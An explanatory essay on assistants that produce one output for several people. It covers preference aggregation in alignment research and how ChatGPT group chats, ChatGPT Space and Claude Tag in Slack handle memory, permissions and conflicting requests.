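# AI Assistants That Serve Several People With One Output

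## When one answer must serve several people

Most AI assistants began as private tools that answered one person's requests. People now also share them in group chats, homes, offices and public threads, where one answer has to serve everybody. For example, two residents of a flat might share an assistant that controls the heating. If one asks for 19 degrees and the other for 22, at least one of them will not get what they asked for, because the living room can have only one temperature. Some rule will decide whose request is met, even if nobody chose that rule and the assistant simply follows the latest request.

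*When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of assistants designed around one user that came to involve other people. The settings include homes where people prefer different temperatures, shared cars, care settings, group trips and workplaces where agents take instructions from several colleagues. Most of the research is recent, with 38 of the 58 papers dating from 2026. The review included only studies that documented or argued for some risk, so its counts show where researchers have found trouble but don't measure how often sharing goes wrong.

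A *principal* is a person or organisation whose instructions an assistant should follow and whose interests it should serve. Both residents are principals. A visitor who feels cold is not, though the visitor's comfort may still matter. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Claude should, for instance, be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation without representing that party. A *joint output* is a single text, action or stored record that several people receive or must live with. *Personalization* means adapting an AI's output to the preferences of the one person receiving it, and *per-user alignment* is the aim of making an AI do what its individual user wants, within limits common to all users.

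### A text, an action, a record

Joint outputs come in three kinds, and they leave different amounts of room for compromise.

The first is a text that everyone sees, such as a reply in a group chat. A text can include several positions. A summary, for example, can report what each side wants. People can still disagree about its tone, its length and above all what it reveals, because one indiscreet sentence reaches the whole group. Chen and colleagues cite work in which models leaked more private information in group conversations than in comparable one-to-one conversations.

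Some actions affect everyone in a group, such as setting the heating, booking a restaurant or sending a letter for a committee. If one resident wants a room at 19 degrees and another wants it at 22, an assistant can't satisfy both by choosing its words carefully. The residents can sometimes divide an action by time or place (cool by day, warm in the evening), but they then have to agree on the division.

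The third kind, a record that everyone draws on, can cause trouble long after it is made. What an assistant stores from one person may shape its answer to another weeks later, when the first person is absent. In the studies that Chen and colleagues collected, shared assistants attached one person's history to someone else and personalized for the wrong person, and shared voice assistants could reveal one user's sensitive information to the next user who asked.

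A single request can lead an assistant to take an action, send a message and save a note. For example, an assistant might book a Thai restaurant for five friends, tell them so in the chat and save a note that the group likes Thai food. If one of the friends dislikes Thai food, the booking affects that person for one dinner, but the note can affect the assistant's later choices for the group for as long as it is kept.

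### The case for serving each person separately

Much alignment research suggests that developers should stop pooling preferences. Developers usually train assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which raters compare pairs of answers, developers fit a reward model that predicts which answer the raters will prefer, and the assistant learns to produce answers that score well. Using one reward for everybody averages out the disagreement between raters.

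In *Personalisation within bounds*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) used the phrase "tyranny of the crowdworker" to describe how a few raters, typically fewer than a hundred and mostly in the United States, shaped models that millions would use. They thought that aligning one model with whole populations might be futile. They expected "micro-alignment" instead, in which many branches of one model each learn from a single user's feedback, within limits that governments and providers set.

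Gârbacea (2026) gives the strongest recent version of the view in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*. If 60% of raters like directness and 40% like caveats, training on the average produces a direct model that suits the 40% poorly every time. Gârbacea also appeals to Arrow's impossibility theorem. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method of combining individual rankings of three or more options can always give a consistent group ranking, respect unanimous preferences, ignore irrelevant alternatives and avoid making one person a dictator. Gârbacea concedes that the theorem does not formally apply to RLHF, but draws the looser lesson that no way of pooling preferences is neutral. Gârbacea therefore argues for giving each user their own model, which would greatly benefit users with minority tastes without making users with majority tastes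 worse off.

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, took a broader approach. They defined three ways in which one model could respect disagreement:

- An *Overton-pluralistic* model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of views that a public finds acceptable.
- A *steerable* model answers faithfully from whatever perspective someone specifies.
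- A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

They also had some evidence that standard alignment training makes models' survey answers less like people's. They measured the distance between the two sets of answers, where zero means identical distributions. For Google's Gemma 7B and respondents in the US, the distance rose from 0.36 before alignment training to 0.52 after it, and it also rose for nearly all the other pairs of models. These models are old, but *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) still uses the three definitions, restating them as complementary objectives that a single system may combine.

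The argument is a good one for private use. If Ana and Ben ask the same question in their own chats, the assistant has little reason to answer both in the same style.

### Where the argument needs a single recipient

Gârbacea's claim that nobody loses fails for groups, because it depends on the 60% and the 40% receiving different texts. If one person from each camp is in the same chat, the caveats that please one will irritate the other. A perfect model of each person would not help, because the assistant would still have to write one reply for both.

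Gârbacea's own limits on personalization rest on the same assumption. Gârbacea would let users set style, tone and length, because these have "primarily internal effects", and would keep accuracy, safety and harm to third parties under universal rules. But in a shared thread everyone reads the same reply, so one user's choice of tone affects the others. The universal rules don't settle a disagreement between 19 and 22 degrees either, since both temperatures are safe.

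Pluralism does somewhat better, at least for texts. An Overton-pluralistic reply can serve a whole group if the group wanted a survey of views rather than a decision. Steerable pluralism needs a perspective to steer towards, and the members disagree about which one to choose. Distributional pluralism works over many answers, so a group that gets only one answer gets a single draw from the distribution, and chance decides whose view prevails. A lottery may be a fair way to choose a dinner, but it is a rule for settling a conflict and needs to be justified like any other.

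Sorensen and colleagues themselves reintroduce pooling in one of their proposed benchmarks, which models each member of a "jury" separately and then combines the members' utilities with a welfare function. Better knowledge of individuals is an input to that function, but someone still has to choose it.

### One "user" in the format, one reward in the training

Current models are designed for one user, even when several people share them. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trace this design to the conversation format and the training objective.

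A chat model receives a conversation as a list of messages, each labeled with a role, usually system, user or assistant. When three people talk, the application has to put all their messages under the user role and write their names in the text. None of the interfaces that Yang and colleagues tested offered a separate role for each person. The model can read the names, but they have no more formal authority than the rest of the text.

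The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, ranks instructions by source, with OpenAI's own rules first, then those of the developer who built the application, then the user's. When two instructions have the same rank, the later one supersedes the earlier. This is sensible when one person changes their mind. Applied literally to two residents who share the user role, it lets whoever spoke last set the thermostat. OpenAI revised the document in August 2026, and the main changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) concern teenagers, unsupported premises and candour about a model's limits. Askell and colleagues likewise rank principals by type: Anthropic, then operators (the businesses that build on Claude), then users, with exceptions. Such a ranking can settle a dispute between a business and its customer, but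 on its own it gives two customers the same rank.

The training objective has a parallel limit, which *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) makes precise. Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that a person prefers answer *a* to answer *b* depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(a \succ b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}}$$

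Even if this formula fits every individual, it generally doesn't fit a mixture of different individuals, whatever single reward one chooses. A second result matters more for groups. Suppose a developer has only pooled comparisons and doesn't know who made which. Under mild assumptions, those data can determine the group's ordering of answers only if the rule for combining people's rewards is a weighted sum, up to a constant. Under any other rule, two sets of individual rewards can fit the same data but produce different group rankings. A developer who wants to protect the worst-off member therefore has to know who wants what.

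None of this proves that models must fail in groups. Yang and colleagues found that leading models handle several named users fairly well until the users conflict. The design has no built-in way to resolve these conflicts. Even the formal model they propose, a weighted sum of users' utilities under rules about authority and access, relies on weights set outside the model.

### Four dinners

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo ask a shared assistant to book one dinner, and each rates four restaurants from 0 to 10.

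| Dinner | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Total | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 125 | 5 |
| X | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | 9 | 6 | 4 | 19 | 216 | 4 |
| Z | 0 | 2 | 10 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

A choice is *Pareto-optimal* when no alternative is better for someone and worse for no one. All four dinners pass: swap any of them for another and somebody's rating falls. So the least controversial principle available eliminates nothing. (It applies equally to a *policy*, a full plan that fixes what an agent does after every possible history of observations.)

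An *aggregation rule* turns several people's preferences into one choice. Choosing the highest total score gives X, which leaves Cleo with nothing. A majority vote also gives X, since Ana and Ben both like it best, so Cleo is outvoted just as the 40% were. Choosing the highest product of scores, known as the Nash rule after John Nash's work on bargaining, gives Y, because a zero from anyone makes the product zero. Choosing the option with the highest minimum score gives W, where nobody falls below 5. If Cleo has authority over the booking, the answer is Z.

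The total, the product and the minimum are all members of one family, which Sorensen and colleagues set out for a jury of any size. For three people it comes to:

$$W=\left(\frac{A^{p}+B^{p}+C^{p}}{3}\right)^{1/p},\qquad p=1-\alpha$$

Here $A$, $B$ and $C$ are Ana's, Ben's and Cleo's ratings of a dinner, $W$ is its score for the group, and α sets how heavily low ratings count. At α = 0 the formula is the plain average, which gives the same ranking as the total. At α = 1 it becomes the geometric mean, which gives the same ranking as the product. As α grows without limit, only the lowest rating matters. For these dinners, X wins until α reaches about 0.125, Y wins from there to just under 5, and dinner W wins beyond that. Y wins across a wide range of attitudes to inequality, which is a reason to favor it. Z doesn't win at any value of α, so the group would choose it only on Cleo's authority.

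These rules also need ratings that mean the same thing from person to person, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that reported values may not. Suppose Cleo had used a scale of 0 to 20, so that each of Cleo's numbers doubled. Y would then replace X as the option with the highest total, and W as the option with the highest minimum. Y would still have the highest product, since doubling one person's ratings doubles every product. But the product depends on where zero lies, so adding five points to each of Cleo's original ratings would put X ahead of Y, by 500 to 486. Asking for rankings avoids the question of scale but makes the choice subject to Arrow's theorem. The theorem is only an analogy for RLHF, but it applies directly to a group ranking a handful of separate options.

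### Rank, pool, mediate or split

The people who design and run shared assistants have four broad responses. They can rank the members with a *precedence rule*, which settles conflicts in favour of the higher-ranked member. The *account holder*, who registered or pays for the assistant and controls its settings, often ranks first. In an organisation, the top rank often goes to the *administrator*, whom the organisation authorises to decide what the assistant may access and do. A precedence rule is quick and predictable, and it can produce Z. They can also pool members' preferences with an aggregation rule, but they must then defend the rule and the scale it uses.

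They can also have the assistant mediate as a *facilitator*, which helps the group discuss and decide but has no vote. Ana and Ben may not know that X is worth nothing to Cleo. Once they learn this, the group might settle on Y or look for a fifth restaurant. Mediation takes time, and the group may still fail to agree.

Finally, they can split the output. For a text, this means giving each member a separate version, called an *individualized view*, which allows personalization again wherever the members do not need to have read the same words. Only some actions can be split. Three friends can each order takeaway from a different kitchen, but the residents of the flat share one living room, which can only be heated to one temperature at a time.

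## ChatGPT's group chats and shared pages

OpenAI has tried two designs for people who want to use ChatGPT together. Group chats put one assistant into a conversation with several people. Space, a shared workspace that came later, lets people edit the same page while each uses their own assistant.

OpenAI began piloting group chats on 13 November 2025 in Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan. A week later, it started extending them to logged-in users worldwide on free and paid personal plans, according to an update to *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025). A user could invite up to twenty people with a link, and anyone in the group could pass the link on.

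People could create new group chats for less than eight months. Since 9 July 2026, nobody has been able to start one, turn a private chat into one or join one through an old link. Members can still read their existing group chats and, outside the UK, can keep writing in them for as long as OpenAI leaves messaging on. OpenAI says in *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT* that ending the pilot "keeps the product simpler today" and lets the company apply what it learned to features that can serve more people. It adds that it still wants ChatGPT to become more collaborative.

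### What the assistant knew about each member

ChatGPT's memory feature carries details from one conversation into another. OpenAI turned it off in group chats, so the assistant neither used what it had stored about the members nor stored anything new. This kept the assistant from repeating in front of friends what one of them had told it in private. Private messages could still reach the group if a user added people to an existing private chat, because ChatGPT copied the whole conversation into the new group chat.

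Without memory, the assistant could learn what people wanted only from what they typed. If Cleo says nothing while planning the dinner with Ana and Ben, the assistant sees that the other two rate restaurant X at 10 but cannot find out that Cleo rates it at 0. Restaurant X then has the highest total, product and minimum, so choosing a fairer aggregation rule from among these would not help Cleo. The design therefore favoured people who spoke up over anyone who was absent.

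Turning memory on would have helped Cleo but reduced her privacy somewhat. If ChatGPT used a private chat about her shellfish allergy to steer the group away from a seafood restaurant without being asked, the others might well guess why. OpenAI said at launch that it was exploring finer controls to let people choose whether and how ChatGPT used memory in a group.

### When it spoke, and whom it answered

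OpenAI trained the model to follow the conversation and decide when to reply and when to stay quiet. Any member could make it reply by mentioning ChatGPT by name. An assistant that answered every message would have been disruptive in a busy chat, and Axios' *ChatGPT slides into our group chats* raised the worry that bots interrupt people or help too much. But members could not fully predict when ChatGPT would speak, and OpenAI did not publish the criteria. If Ana and Ben are talking Cleo into restaurant X, whether the assistant stays quiet or asks for Cleo's opinion can change where they eat.

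Everyone in a chat shared the same custom instructions, which set the assistant's tone or give it background. Using one style for the whole group avoids the problem that Gârbacea's per-user styles have in group chats, but the assistant no longer adjusted to each member. If Ana wants two lines and Ben wants the reasoning, they have to agree on one instruction. The announcement did not specify whose wording would apply if they kept changing it.

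Each reply counted against the usage allowance of the person ChatGPT was answering, and that person's plan also determined which models could write the reply. A reply that the whole group read was therefore counted as if it were a private answer to one member. This meant the group's creator didn't have to use up their own allowance on everyone's questions. But the same question could get a better answer if a paying subscriber asked it, so a group with one subscriber had a reason to have that person ask its hard questions.

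OpenAI wrote a precedence rule only for membership. Members could remove one another, but nobody could remove the creator, who could only choose to leave. The rule gave the creator no extra say over ChatGPT's answers. Ana could end an argument with Ben by removing him, and the announcement mentioned no vote or appeal. I expect few friends would do this over a dinner, but it is more likely among near-strangers who joined through a forwarded link.

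### The most protected member sets the limit

If anyone under 18 used a group chat, ChatGPT automatically reduced sensitive content for everyone in it. The general rule is that a group may see only what each member could see alone. This suits joint outputs well, because the assistant cannot show a frank paragraph to the adults and hide it from the teenager. The rule also needs very little information. The assistant only has to know that one member is 17, whereas it would need comparable ratings from everyone to pick the dinner with the highest minimum rating.

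Adults discussing a grandparent's cancer treatment in a family chat may get more guarded answers because a teenage cousin is in it. Since a new member can tighten the limit on content but never loosen it, larger groups will tend to get more cautious answers. Members could also remove one another, which gave adults who wanted franker answers an incentive to remove the teenager.

OpenAI's *Projects in ChatGPT*, a help page on folders of chats, files and instructions that people can share, contains a second rule of this kind. On personal accounts, OpenAI may use a shared project's data to improve its models only if the owner and every contributor have left the relevant setting on, so one refusal protects everybody. If each of ten people independently had an 80% chance of leaving the setting on, all ten would do so only about 11% of the time. This rule is easier to defend than the age rule because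 when one member refuses, OpenAI gives up the data and the other members lose nothing.

The rule works only when everyone agrees which setting is more protective. Less sensitive content is safer for a teenager, and less use of data is more private, but neither 19 nor 22 degrees is the protective setting for a living room unless somebody's health depends on it. Members can also need opposite protections. One person recovering from an eating disorder may want no numbers about food, while another with diabetes needs the carbohydrate count of every dish. Someone then has to weigh these needs against each other, which the rule was meant to avoid.

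### An impartial referee with no rulebook

The announcement suggested using group chats to find "a restaurant that fits everyone's tastes" or to settle a friendly debate with "an impartial referee". An impartial assistant can settle a debate about which of two films came out first by looking up the answer. To settle a disagreement about where to eat, it also needs a rule for deciding which option wins, and OpenAI offered none. Impartiality isn't enough to determine that rule, because choosing by the highest total and choosing by the highest minimum both treat Ana, Ben and Cleo alike but lead to different restaurants.

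A human mediator can stay impartial by leaving the decision to the parties. ChatGPT could have done the same by listing options and asking people to choose, but the announcement didn't require it to. If a member had asked for a single recommendation, ChatGPT would presumably have given one based on what the group had said so far.

### An assistant for each editor

OpenAI introduced Space on 29 September 2026, at first for its Pro, Business and Enterprise customers. On 20 November it began extending Space to subscribers aged 18 and over on the cheaper Plus plan (Aubard, 2026, *ChatGPT Space arrive dans Plus et prend la place de la Bibliothèque*). Space is centred on Pages, documents that several people can edit by hand or with ChatGPT's help. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe collaborators working on the same Page "with each person using their own ChatGPT".

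This brings back the private assistant that group chats had removed. During the group chat pilot, David Petrou, founder of a rival service called Continua, complained to Axios about friends who each consult ChatGPT and then report what it told them, which felt to him like "dueling ChatGPT responses". The complaint helped promote his own product, which puts one bot into a group's existing chat, but it also describes fairly well what can happen on a Page.

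Suppose Ana and Ben are colleagues writing a project plan. In the paragraph that gives the launch date, Ana wants to state the date firmly and Ben wants to hedge it.

1. Ana asks ChatGPT to make the paragraph shorter and commit to 3 March. In that private session Ana explains that a client has demanded a firm date.
2. The new paragraph appears on the Page, where everyone with access can read it. Ana's explanation does not, because sharing a Page gives other people no access to private chats or memory.
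3. Ben finds the paragraph too confident and asks a separate ChatGPT session to add two conditions. That assistant has Ben's request and the paragraph as Ana left it. Unless Ana put the reason on the Page or in a comment, it knows nothing about the client.
4. Ben's version replaces Ana's. Ana can now ask for another rewrite, and so can Ben after that.

Each assistant followed clear instructions from one person, so neither faced a conflict between principals, but their edits to the document conflict. OpenAI's release notes for Pages set no order of priority between two editors and do not explain what happens if two rewrites of one paragraph arrive at the same moment. On an ordinary shared page, the last edit stands until somebody changes it. The *Model Spec*'s preference for the latest instruction leads to the same outcome, but a model applying it in a group chat would at least have read both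 instructions.

The owner of a Page decides who may view it and who may edit it, according to *챗GPT 스페이스, 월 20달러 플러스로 확대…무료 계정은 공유 페이지조차 못 연다* (송, 2026), a Korean news report that draws on OpenAI's help pages. This can prevent some disputes, since an owner who is tired of Ben's conditions can limit Ben to viewing. When two people can both edit, the one with more stamina or money has some advantage. A Plus user who has run out of messages can still edit by hand, while a colleague with a larger allowance can keep asking for rewrites.

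Leaving all this to the members is a reasonable option. People have edited shared documents for years without a formal rule for disagreements, and they usually manage by talking. Rival edits are also easier to notice than a compromise that one assistant has built into a single reply without saying so. This works less well when people stop watching. Keverenge (2026), in *ChatGPT's new Space wants to replace the copy-paste dance with Google Docs*, reported at the launch that a comment on a Page can hand work to a Dot, one of OpenAI's always-on agents. If Ana and Ben each gave a Dot the job of keeping the plan in order, the two agents could in principle keep revising the same paragraph while both colleagues slept.

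A member of a shared project can branch a colleague's chat, which continues it in a new thread and leaves the original unchanged. Ana and Ben could each develop a version of the plan and compare them, but they would still have to pick one before sending the plan to the client.

### Who can read text from a restricted file

Suppose Ben can open a salary spreadsheet that Ana and Cleo can't, and the project plan needs a figure for staff costs. How Ben brings in the salaries determines who can see them.

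Aubard found in OpenAI's documentation that a linked file can keep its own access restrictions, so if Ben links to the spreadsheet, Ana and Cleo may see the link but be unable to open the file. If Ben uploads the spreadsheet to the Page, 송 reports, the file takes on the Page's permissions, and everyone who can view the Page can open it. If Ben copies one salary into a sentence, or asks ChatGPT to write the sentence from the file, the salary becomes ordinary text on the Page and the file's restrictions don't apply to it. OpenAI says that information added to a Page is visible to the people who can view the Page.

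Pages inside other pages inherit the permissions of the page above them, and moving a Page later can also change who has access. If Ben withdraws Cleo's invitation, Cleo may still be able to read the plan through the page above it or through the space, so Ben would have to check access to both as well as the invitation.

Ben might not even know the salary is there. With Memory on, ChatGPT can draw on a user's earlier conversations when it writes or revises a Page, and OpenAI says Memory may also use other sources, including files and connected apps such as Gmail. Kárník (2026) points out in *ChatGPT Space dostanou i předplatitelé Plus* that someone who sends a colleague a plan written this way may not know everything that ended up in it. The earlier chats stay private, but the colleague can see any details from them that ChatGPT put on the Page.

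Space therefore reverses OpenAI's choice for group chats, where memory was off for everyone. The benefit is limited. Ana's assistant can now draw on Ana's preferences, and Ben's on Ben's, but if Cleo only reads the plan and never edits it, no assistant working on the Page has any information about Cleo. The reversal also weakens protection. Ana can turn Memory off, but 송 reports that the assistant of a collaborator who leaves it on may still retain what the Page contained, including what Ana wrote. In group chats, by contrast, the most protected member's limit applied to everyone.

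## Claude in workplace Slack channels

Anthropic's Claude Tag puts one Claude into a channel (a shared conversation) on Slack, the workplace messaging service, and lets everyone there give it work, whereas Space gives each person who edits a page their own assistant. A member types @Claude and a request, Claude works on it in a thread under the message, and any colleague can pick up the task where the last person left off. Anthropic launched the product in beta on 23 June 2026 for organisations on its Team and Enterprise plans. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) reported that an internal version was already creating 65% of the company's product team's code.

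An agent that can edit code and query company databases needs limits on what it may access, and Anthropic has worked these out in detail. Anthropic has published much less about what happens when two colleagues want Claude to do different things.

### Whose permissions apply?

A personal assistant can use its user's permissions. If Ana connects a Google Drive account, the assistant can open whatever Ana can open. In Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026), Noah Zweben, who works on the company's coding agent, gives two reasons why this doesn't work in a channel. Agents now schedule their own tasks and respond to events long after the person who asked has logged off, and a channel has many users. Zweben imagines three engineers and a product manager debugging together and asks, "when more than one person is steering, whose permissions apply?" Zweben answers that no one person would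 always be the right choice.

Basing Claude's permissions on those of the people in a Slack thread causes problems. Suppose Ana starts a thread about a bug, and Cleo, a colleague in marketing, later asks Claude to check some customer records. If Claude uses the permissions of whoever started the thread, Cleo can look things up with Ana's permissions. If it uses the permissions of whoever spoke last, Cleo's question may cause it to lose access to the code halfway through the job. If it pools everyone's permissions, each member can reach everything that any other member can.

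The point about autonomy is weaker on its own. A scheduled job could keep running under its creator's account, though someone would have to deal with the job when that person left the company. Having several users is the harder problem, because it arises even when all of them are present.

Anthropic gives Claude its own accounts, an approach the company calls *agent identity*. Claude posts in Slack as the Claude app, proposes code changes on GitHub as the Claude GitHub App, and uses a service account (one that belongs to a piece of software) for each of its other tools. The administrator decides which tools and files Claude can use in each channel. The public channels in a workspace share one identity, but each private channel has its own, and what Claude learns in a private channel stays there.

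### From the tag to the reply

Suppose Cleo wants a chart of last week's signups. Anthropic's technical documentation describes what happens to such a request.

1. Cleo tags Claude in the channel and asks for the chart, which starts a new session.
2. Anthropic starts a sandbox for the thread. This is an isolated computing environment where Claude can read files and run code. It contains none of the credentials (passwords and keys) that the administrator has set up.
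3. Claude needs figures from the company's data warehouse, so it sends a request out of the sandbox. The request has to pass through Agent Proxy, a gateway that blocks any destination the channel's rules don't allow.
4. If the rules allow the request, Agent Proxy fetches the matching credential from a separate store and attaches it. Neither the model nor the sandbox receives the key, so nobody can persuade Claude to print it in the channel.
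5. The warehouse returns the figures and Claude posts the chart in the thread, where everyone in the channel can read it.

No one checks whether Cleo is allowed to query the warehouse. Anthropic presents this as an advantage: "What Claude can do never changes based on who asked." The proxy keeps the key secret, but everyone in the channel can see the figures once Claude posts them.

If Cleo sends the same request in a one-to-one direct message, the session runs on Cleo's own Claude account, with Cleo's connections and credentials, so Claude can't query the warehouse if Cleo can't. The answer goes only to Cleo, and the usage counts against Cleo's subscription. This is ordinary per-user alignment, and it works because there is one user. It stops working when another person is present, even in private. Under Anthropic's rules as of 4 December 2026, Claude goes back to its own service accounts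 in a group direct message, and the organisation pays.

### Reading a file through Claude

A member who can't open a code repository can ask Claude to read it if the administrator has given the channel's Claude access. Zweben calls this "unusual" but necessary for agents that work with whole teams. People already do something similar when they ask an engineer what the code does. But the engineer can decide whether that colleague should have the answer, while Claude's access rules don't depend on who is asking.

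An example makes the alternatives easier to compare. Everyone in a channel can open the company wiki. Ben can also open the code, and Ana can also open the code, the sales figures and the salaries. The administrator has considered giving the channel's Claude access to the wiki, the code and the sales figures.

| Rule for what Claude can reach | When Ana asks | When Ben asks | When Cleo asks |
|---|---|---|---|
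| Whatever the person asking can open | Wiki, code, sales, salaries | Wiki, code | Wiki |
| The channel's grant (Claude Tag) | Wiki, code, sales | Wiki, code, sales | Wiki, code, sales |
| Only what every member can open | Wiki | Wiki | Wiki |
| The grant, limited to what the person asking can open | Wiki, code, sales | Wiki, code | Wiki |

An administrator can get the third row by cutting the channel's grant down to suit what Zweben calls its "least-privileged member". This works like the age rule in ChatGPT's group chats, where the youngest member set the limit for everyone. It is simple if permissions are nested, as they are here, since Cleo can open less than Ben and Ben less than Ana. But if Ana could open contracts and no code, and Ben code and no contracts, neither would be the least privileged. The administrator would then have to find the overlap. If $P$ stands for what each person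 can open, the grant $G$ exposes nothing new to anyone only if

$$G \subseteq P_{\text{Ana}} \cap P_{\text{Ben}} \cap P_{\text{Cleo}}$$

In a channel of forty people from six departments, the overlap may be little more than the wiki and the holiday calendar.

Anthropic automatically restricts Claude in Slack channels that include outsiders. By default, Claude doesn't answer in a channel with a Slack guest, such as a contractor. An administrator can instead choose a setting called "Channel only", which limits Claude to what somebody attached directly to that channel, without anything inherited from the wider workspace, while a guest is present. A conversation that began before the guest arrived has to start again with the reduced access. An ordinary colleague who joins can use whatever the channel's Claude can reach, so the administrator has to remember to review that access.

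Zweben reports that Anthropic found Claude more useful with each system it could access, because it could combine a document, a ticket and a database query in one answer. Zweben also reports that the teams who get the most from Claude grant it broad access from the start. Even so, Zweben advises administrators to start with baseline access in a few channels, read the audit trail, and then add one grant at a time where the work justifies it. A bank or hospital with strict internal limits on sharing information has good reason to follow this more cautious approach.

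Anthropic plans to offer the option in the last row of the table to organisations with complex clearances. Claude would act only when the channel's grant and the requester's own permissions both allowed it. Cleo then couldn't get Claude to read the code, but she could still read Claude's answer when Ana asks the same question in the same thread. Keeping restricted information from people who read a joint output requires either the approach in the third row or a private reply.

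### Restricted members

By default, anyone in a channel with Claude can give it work. On the Enterprise plan, an administrator can limit this to people with certain roles, but the limit applies across the whole workspace. So the administrator can't let only Ana direct Claude in the launch channel while still letting Ben use it elsewhere.

Restricted members can still post in threads that their colleagues start. In July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Restrict where Claude Tag operates*, Claude could see that a restricted member had replied but couldn't see the text. As of 4 December 2026, Anthropic passes the text to Claude, marked to show that the sender isn't allowed to use Claude. Claude can read the message as context but doesn't act on it.

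The change can keep Claude from relying on outdated information. Suppose Ben is restricted and writes "the client has moved the launch to 10 March". Under the old rule, Claude could draft a plan with the wrong date while every human in the thread knew the right one. But context and instructions can be hard to tell apart. If Ben writes "the plan has to say 10 March", he might be passing on news about the client or giving an order, and the model has to decide which. The old rule was cruder, but it didn't depend on the model's judgment, and models sometimes get such judgments wrong in tests.

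### When two colleagues disagree

Suppose Ana asks Claude to draft the launch plan with a firm date of 3 March, and Ben replies in the thread asking it to add two conditions. Claude has access to the plan and both colleagues may direct it, so the access rules don't determine how Claude should handle the two requests together.

Anthropic's *Best practices for using @Claude* tells teams that anyone in the thread can redirect the work and that "a reply from any of you counts as direction". Read literally, this means Ben's reply and Ana's next one both count, so the plan would follow whoever wrote last. Ana and Ben got the same result with separate assistants on a Page, but the Slack thread is better in one way, because a single Claude has read both requests and can point out that they clash.

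In *Claude Tag*, a Hacker News discussion that the user adocomplete opened when the product came out, one commenter worried about a co-worker who "hijacks your Claude session with a worse idea". Another asked what would stop a colleague's casual "could you fold in" from derailing a task. Somebody who appears to work on the product replied that Claude gets a signal showing who started a conversation and who joined later. When people disagree about an approach, this person wrote, Claude waits for them to resolve it and corrects any misunderstandings in the meantime.

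The source is only a forum comment, and it gives no figures on how reliably Claude does this. If it is accurate, Claude acts as a facilitator in open disagreements and leaves the decision to the members. That seems right for a launch date, which Ana and Ben can discuss for ten minutes without losing anything. It works less well when delay favours one side. If Ana wants to release a fix tonight and Ben wants to hold it, an agent that waits for them to agree gives Ben what he wants.

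Claude also has to recognise that there is a disagreement. Ben's request to "add two conditions" looks helpful, and if Ana is in a meeting, nobody will object until the plan has gone to the client. Waiting therefore favours people who object in time, as ChatGPT's group chats favoured people who spoke up.

Colleagues can also clash over standing settings. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, a channel's instructions take priority over what Claude remembers, and any channel member who belongs to the organisation's Claude account can edit them unless an administrator has blocked this. If Ana sets two-line replies, Ben can change the instructions to ask for full explanations the next day. Any member can also quiet Claude or remove it from the channel, according to Anthropic's *When Claude responds*, so one person can take it away from everyone until someone adds it back.

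Administrators can cap what a channel spends in a billing period but can't cap what one member spends there. If Ana's large jobs use up the channel's allowance before the period ends, Claude declines Ben's small ones until an administrator raises the limit. In ChatGPT's group chats, each reply counted toward the usage limit of the person it answered, so one member couldn't use up another's allowance.

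### When the task uses one person's own tools

Anthropic does give the requester the final say over one kind of task. Members can now let Claude use their own calendar, email or other connected tools for a request they make in a channel. According to Anthropic's *Personal connectors*, as of 2 December 2026, Claude sends the requester a prompt that nobody else can see. The requester can allow the work, allow it but review every result before it appears, or refuse.

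Anthropic has designed Claude to take direction on a task only from the person who requested it and to treat other people's messages as information. If Ana asks Claude to find a free half-hour in her calendar and Ben writes "make it Friday", Claude can take note of Ben's preference, but Ana decides. This rule is easy to justify because the calendar is Ana's, but it doesn't help with a launch plan that Ana and Ben both have a claim to.

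The feature also brings back part of the "act as the user" model that Zweben rejected. In July, Anthropic didn't allow personal connectors in channels. By 10 September it had opened them to a limited number of organisations, according to Anthropic's *Personal connectors in channels*, and by December they were on for every organisation on the Team plan. Zweben had argued in June that a shared channel could never become "a side door into someone's private documents", because no personal credentials were used. Personal credentials are now sometimes used, though only their owner can bring them in.

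Anthropic has added a check that holds back results that look sensitive, such as salaries or health information, until the requester approves them. Anthropic warns that the check is "a screen, not a guarantee" and that it doesn't consider whether the other people in the channel have the same access. If Ana asks for a summary of a confidential document and the check doesn't flag it, Claude can post the summary where Ben and Cleo can read it. Ana can choose to review every result, which is safer, but she then has to remember who is in the channel.

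### What the general rulebooks add

Claude's constitution ranks operators, the businesses that deploy Claude, above users. In a Slack channel, the administrator's settings are roughly equivalent to the operator's instructions, and the members are users.

Askell and colleagues let operators widen or narrow what users may change and extend users more trust on particular matters, such as by telling Claude to believe what users say about their occupations. An organisation could use this to divide authority by area. The channel's instructions might make Ana responsible for what the plan promises the client and Ben responsible for its budget. Many companies already divide work this way, and a couple of sentences in the instructions would settle many disputes. Some would remain because areas overlap. For example, a later launch costs money and disappoints the client, so Ana and Ben could both claim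 authority over the date.

If nobody has assigned roles, the constitution calls for Claude to use discernment where they are ambiguous or clear only from context. Askell and colleagues expected to give more detailed guidance later. Claude might infer from a job title or earlier threads that Ana leads the project, as a sensible new employee would. But Ben can't see Claude making this inference, and a person who writes confidently may look more senior than they are.

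Under the constitution, Claude should also be wary of text in a user's message that supposedly comes from the operator if the text loosens a restriction, but can be less wary if it asks for more caution. This guidance concerns unverified authority, not disagreements between colleagues. Applying it to those disagreements would favour whoever wants Claude to hold back. That is often wise before an irreversible action such as deleting a database, but it would be a poor general rule because a member could block any project by asking for more care.

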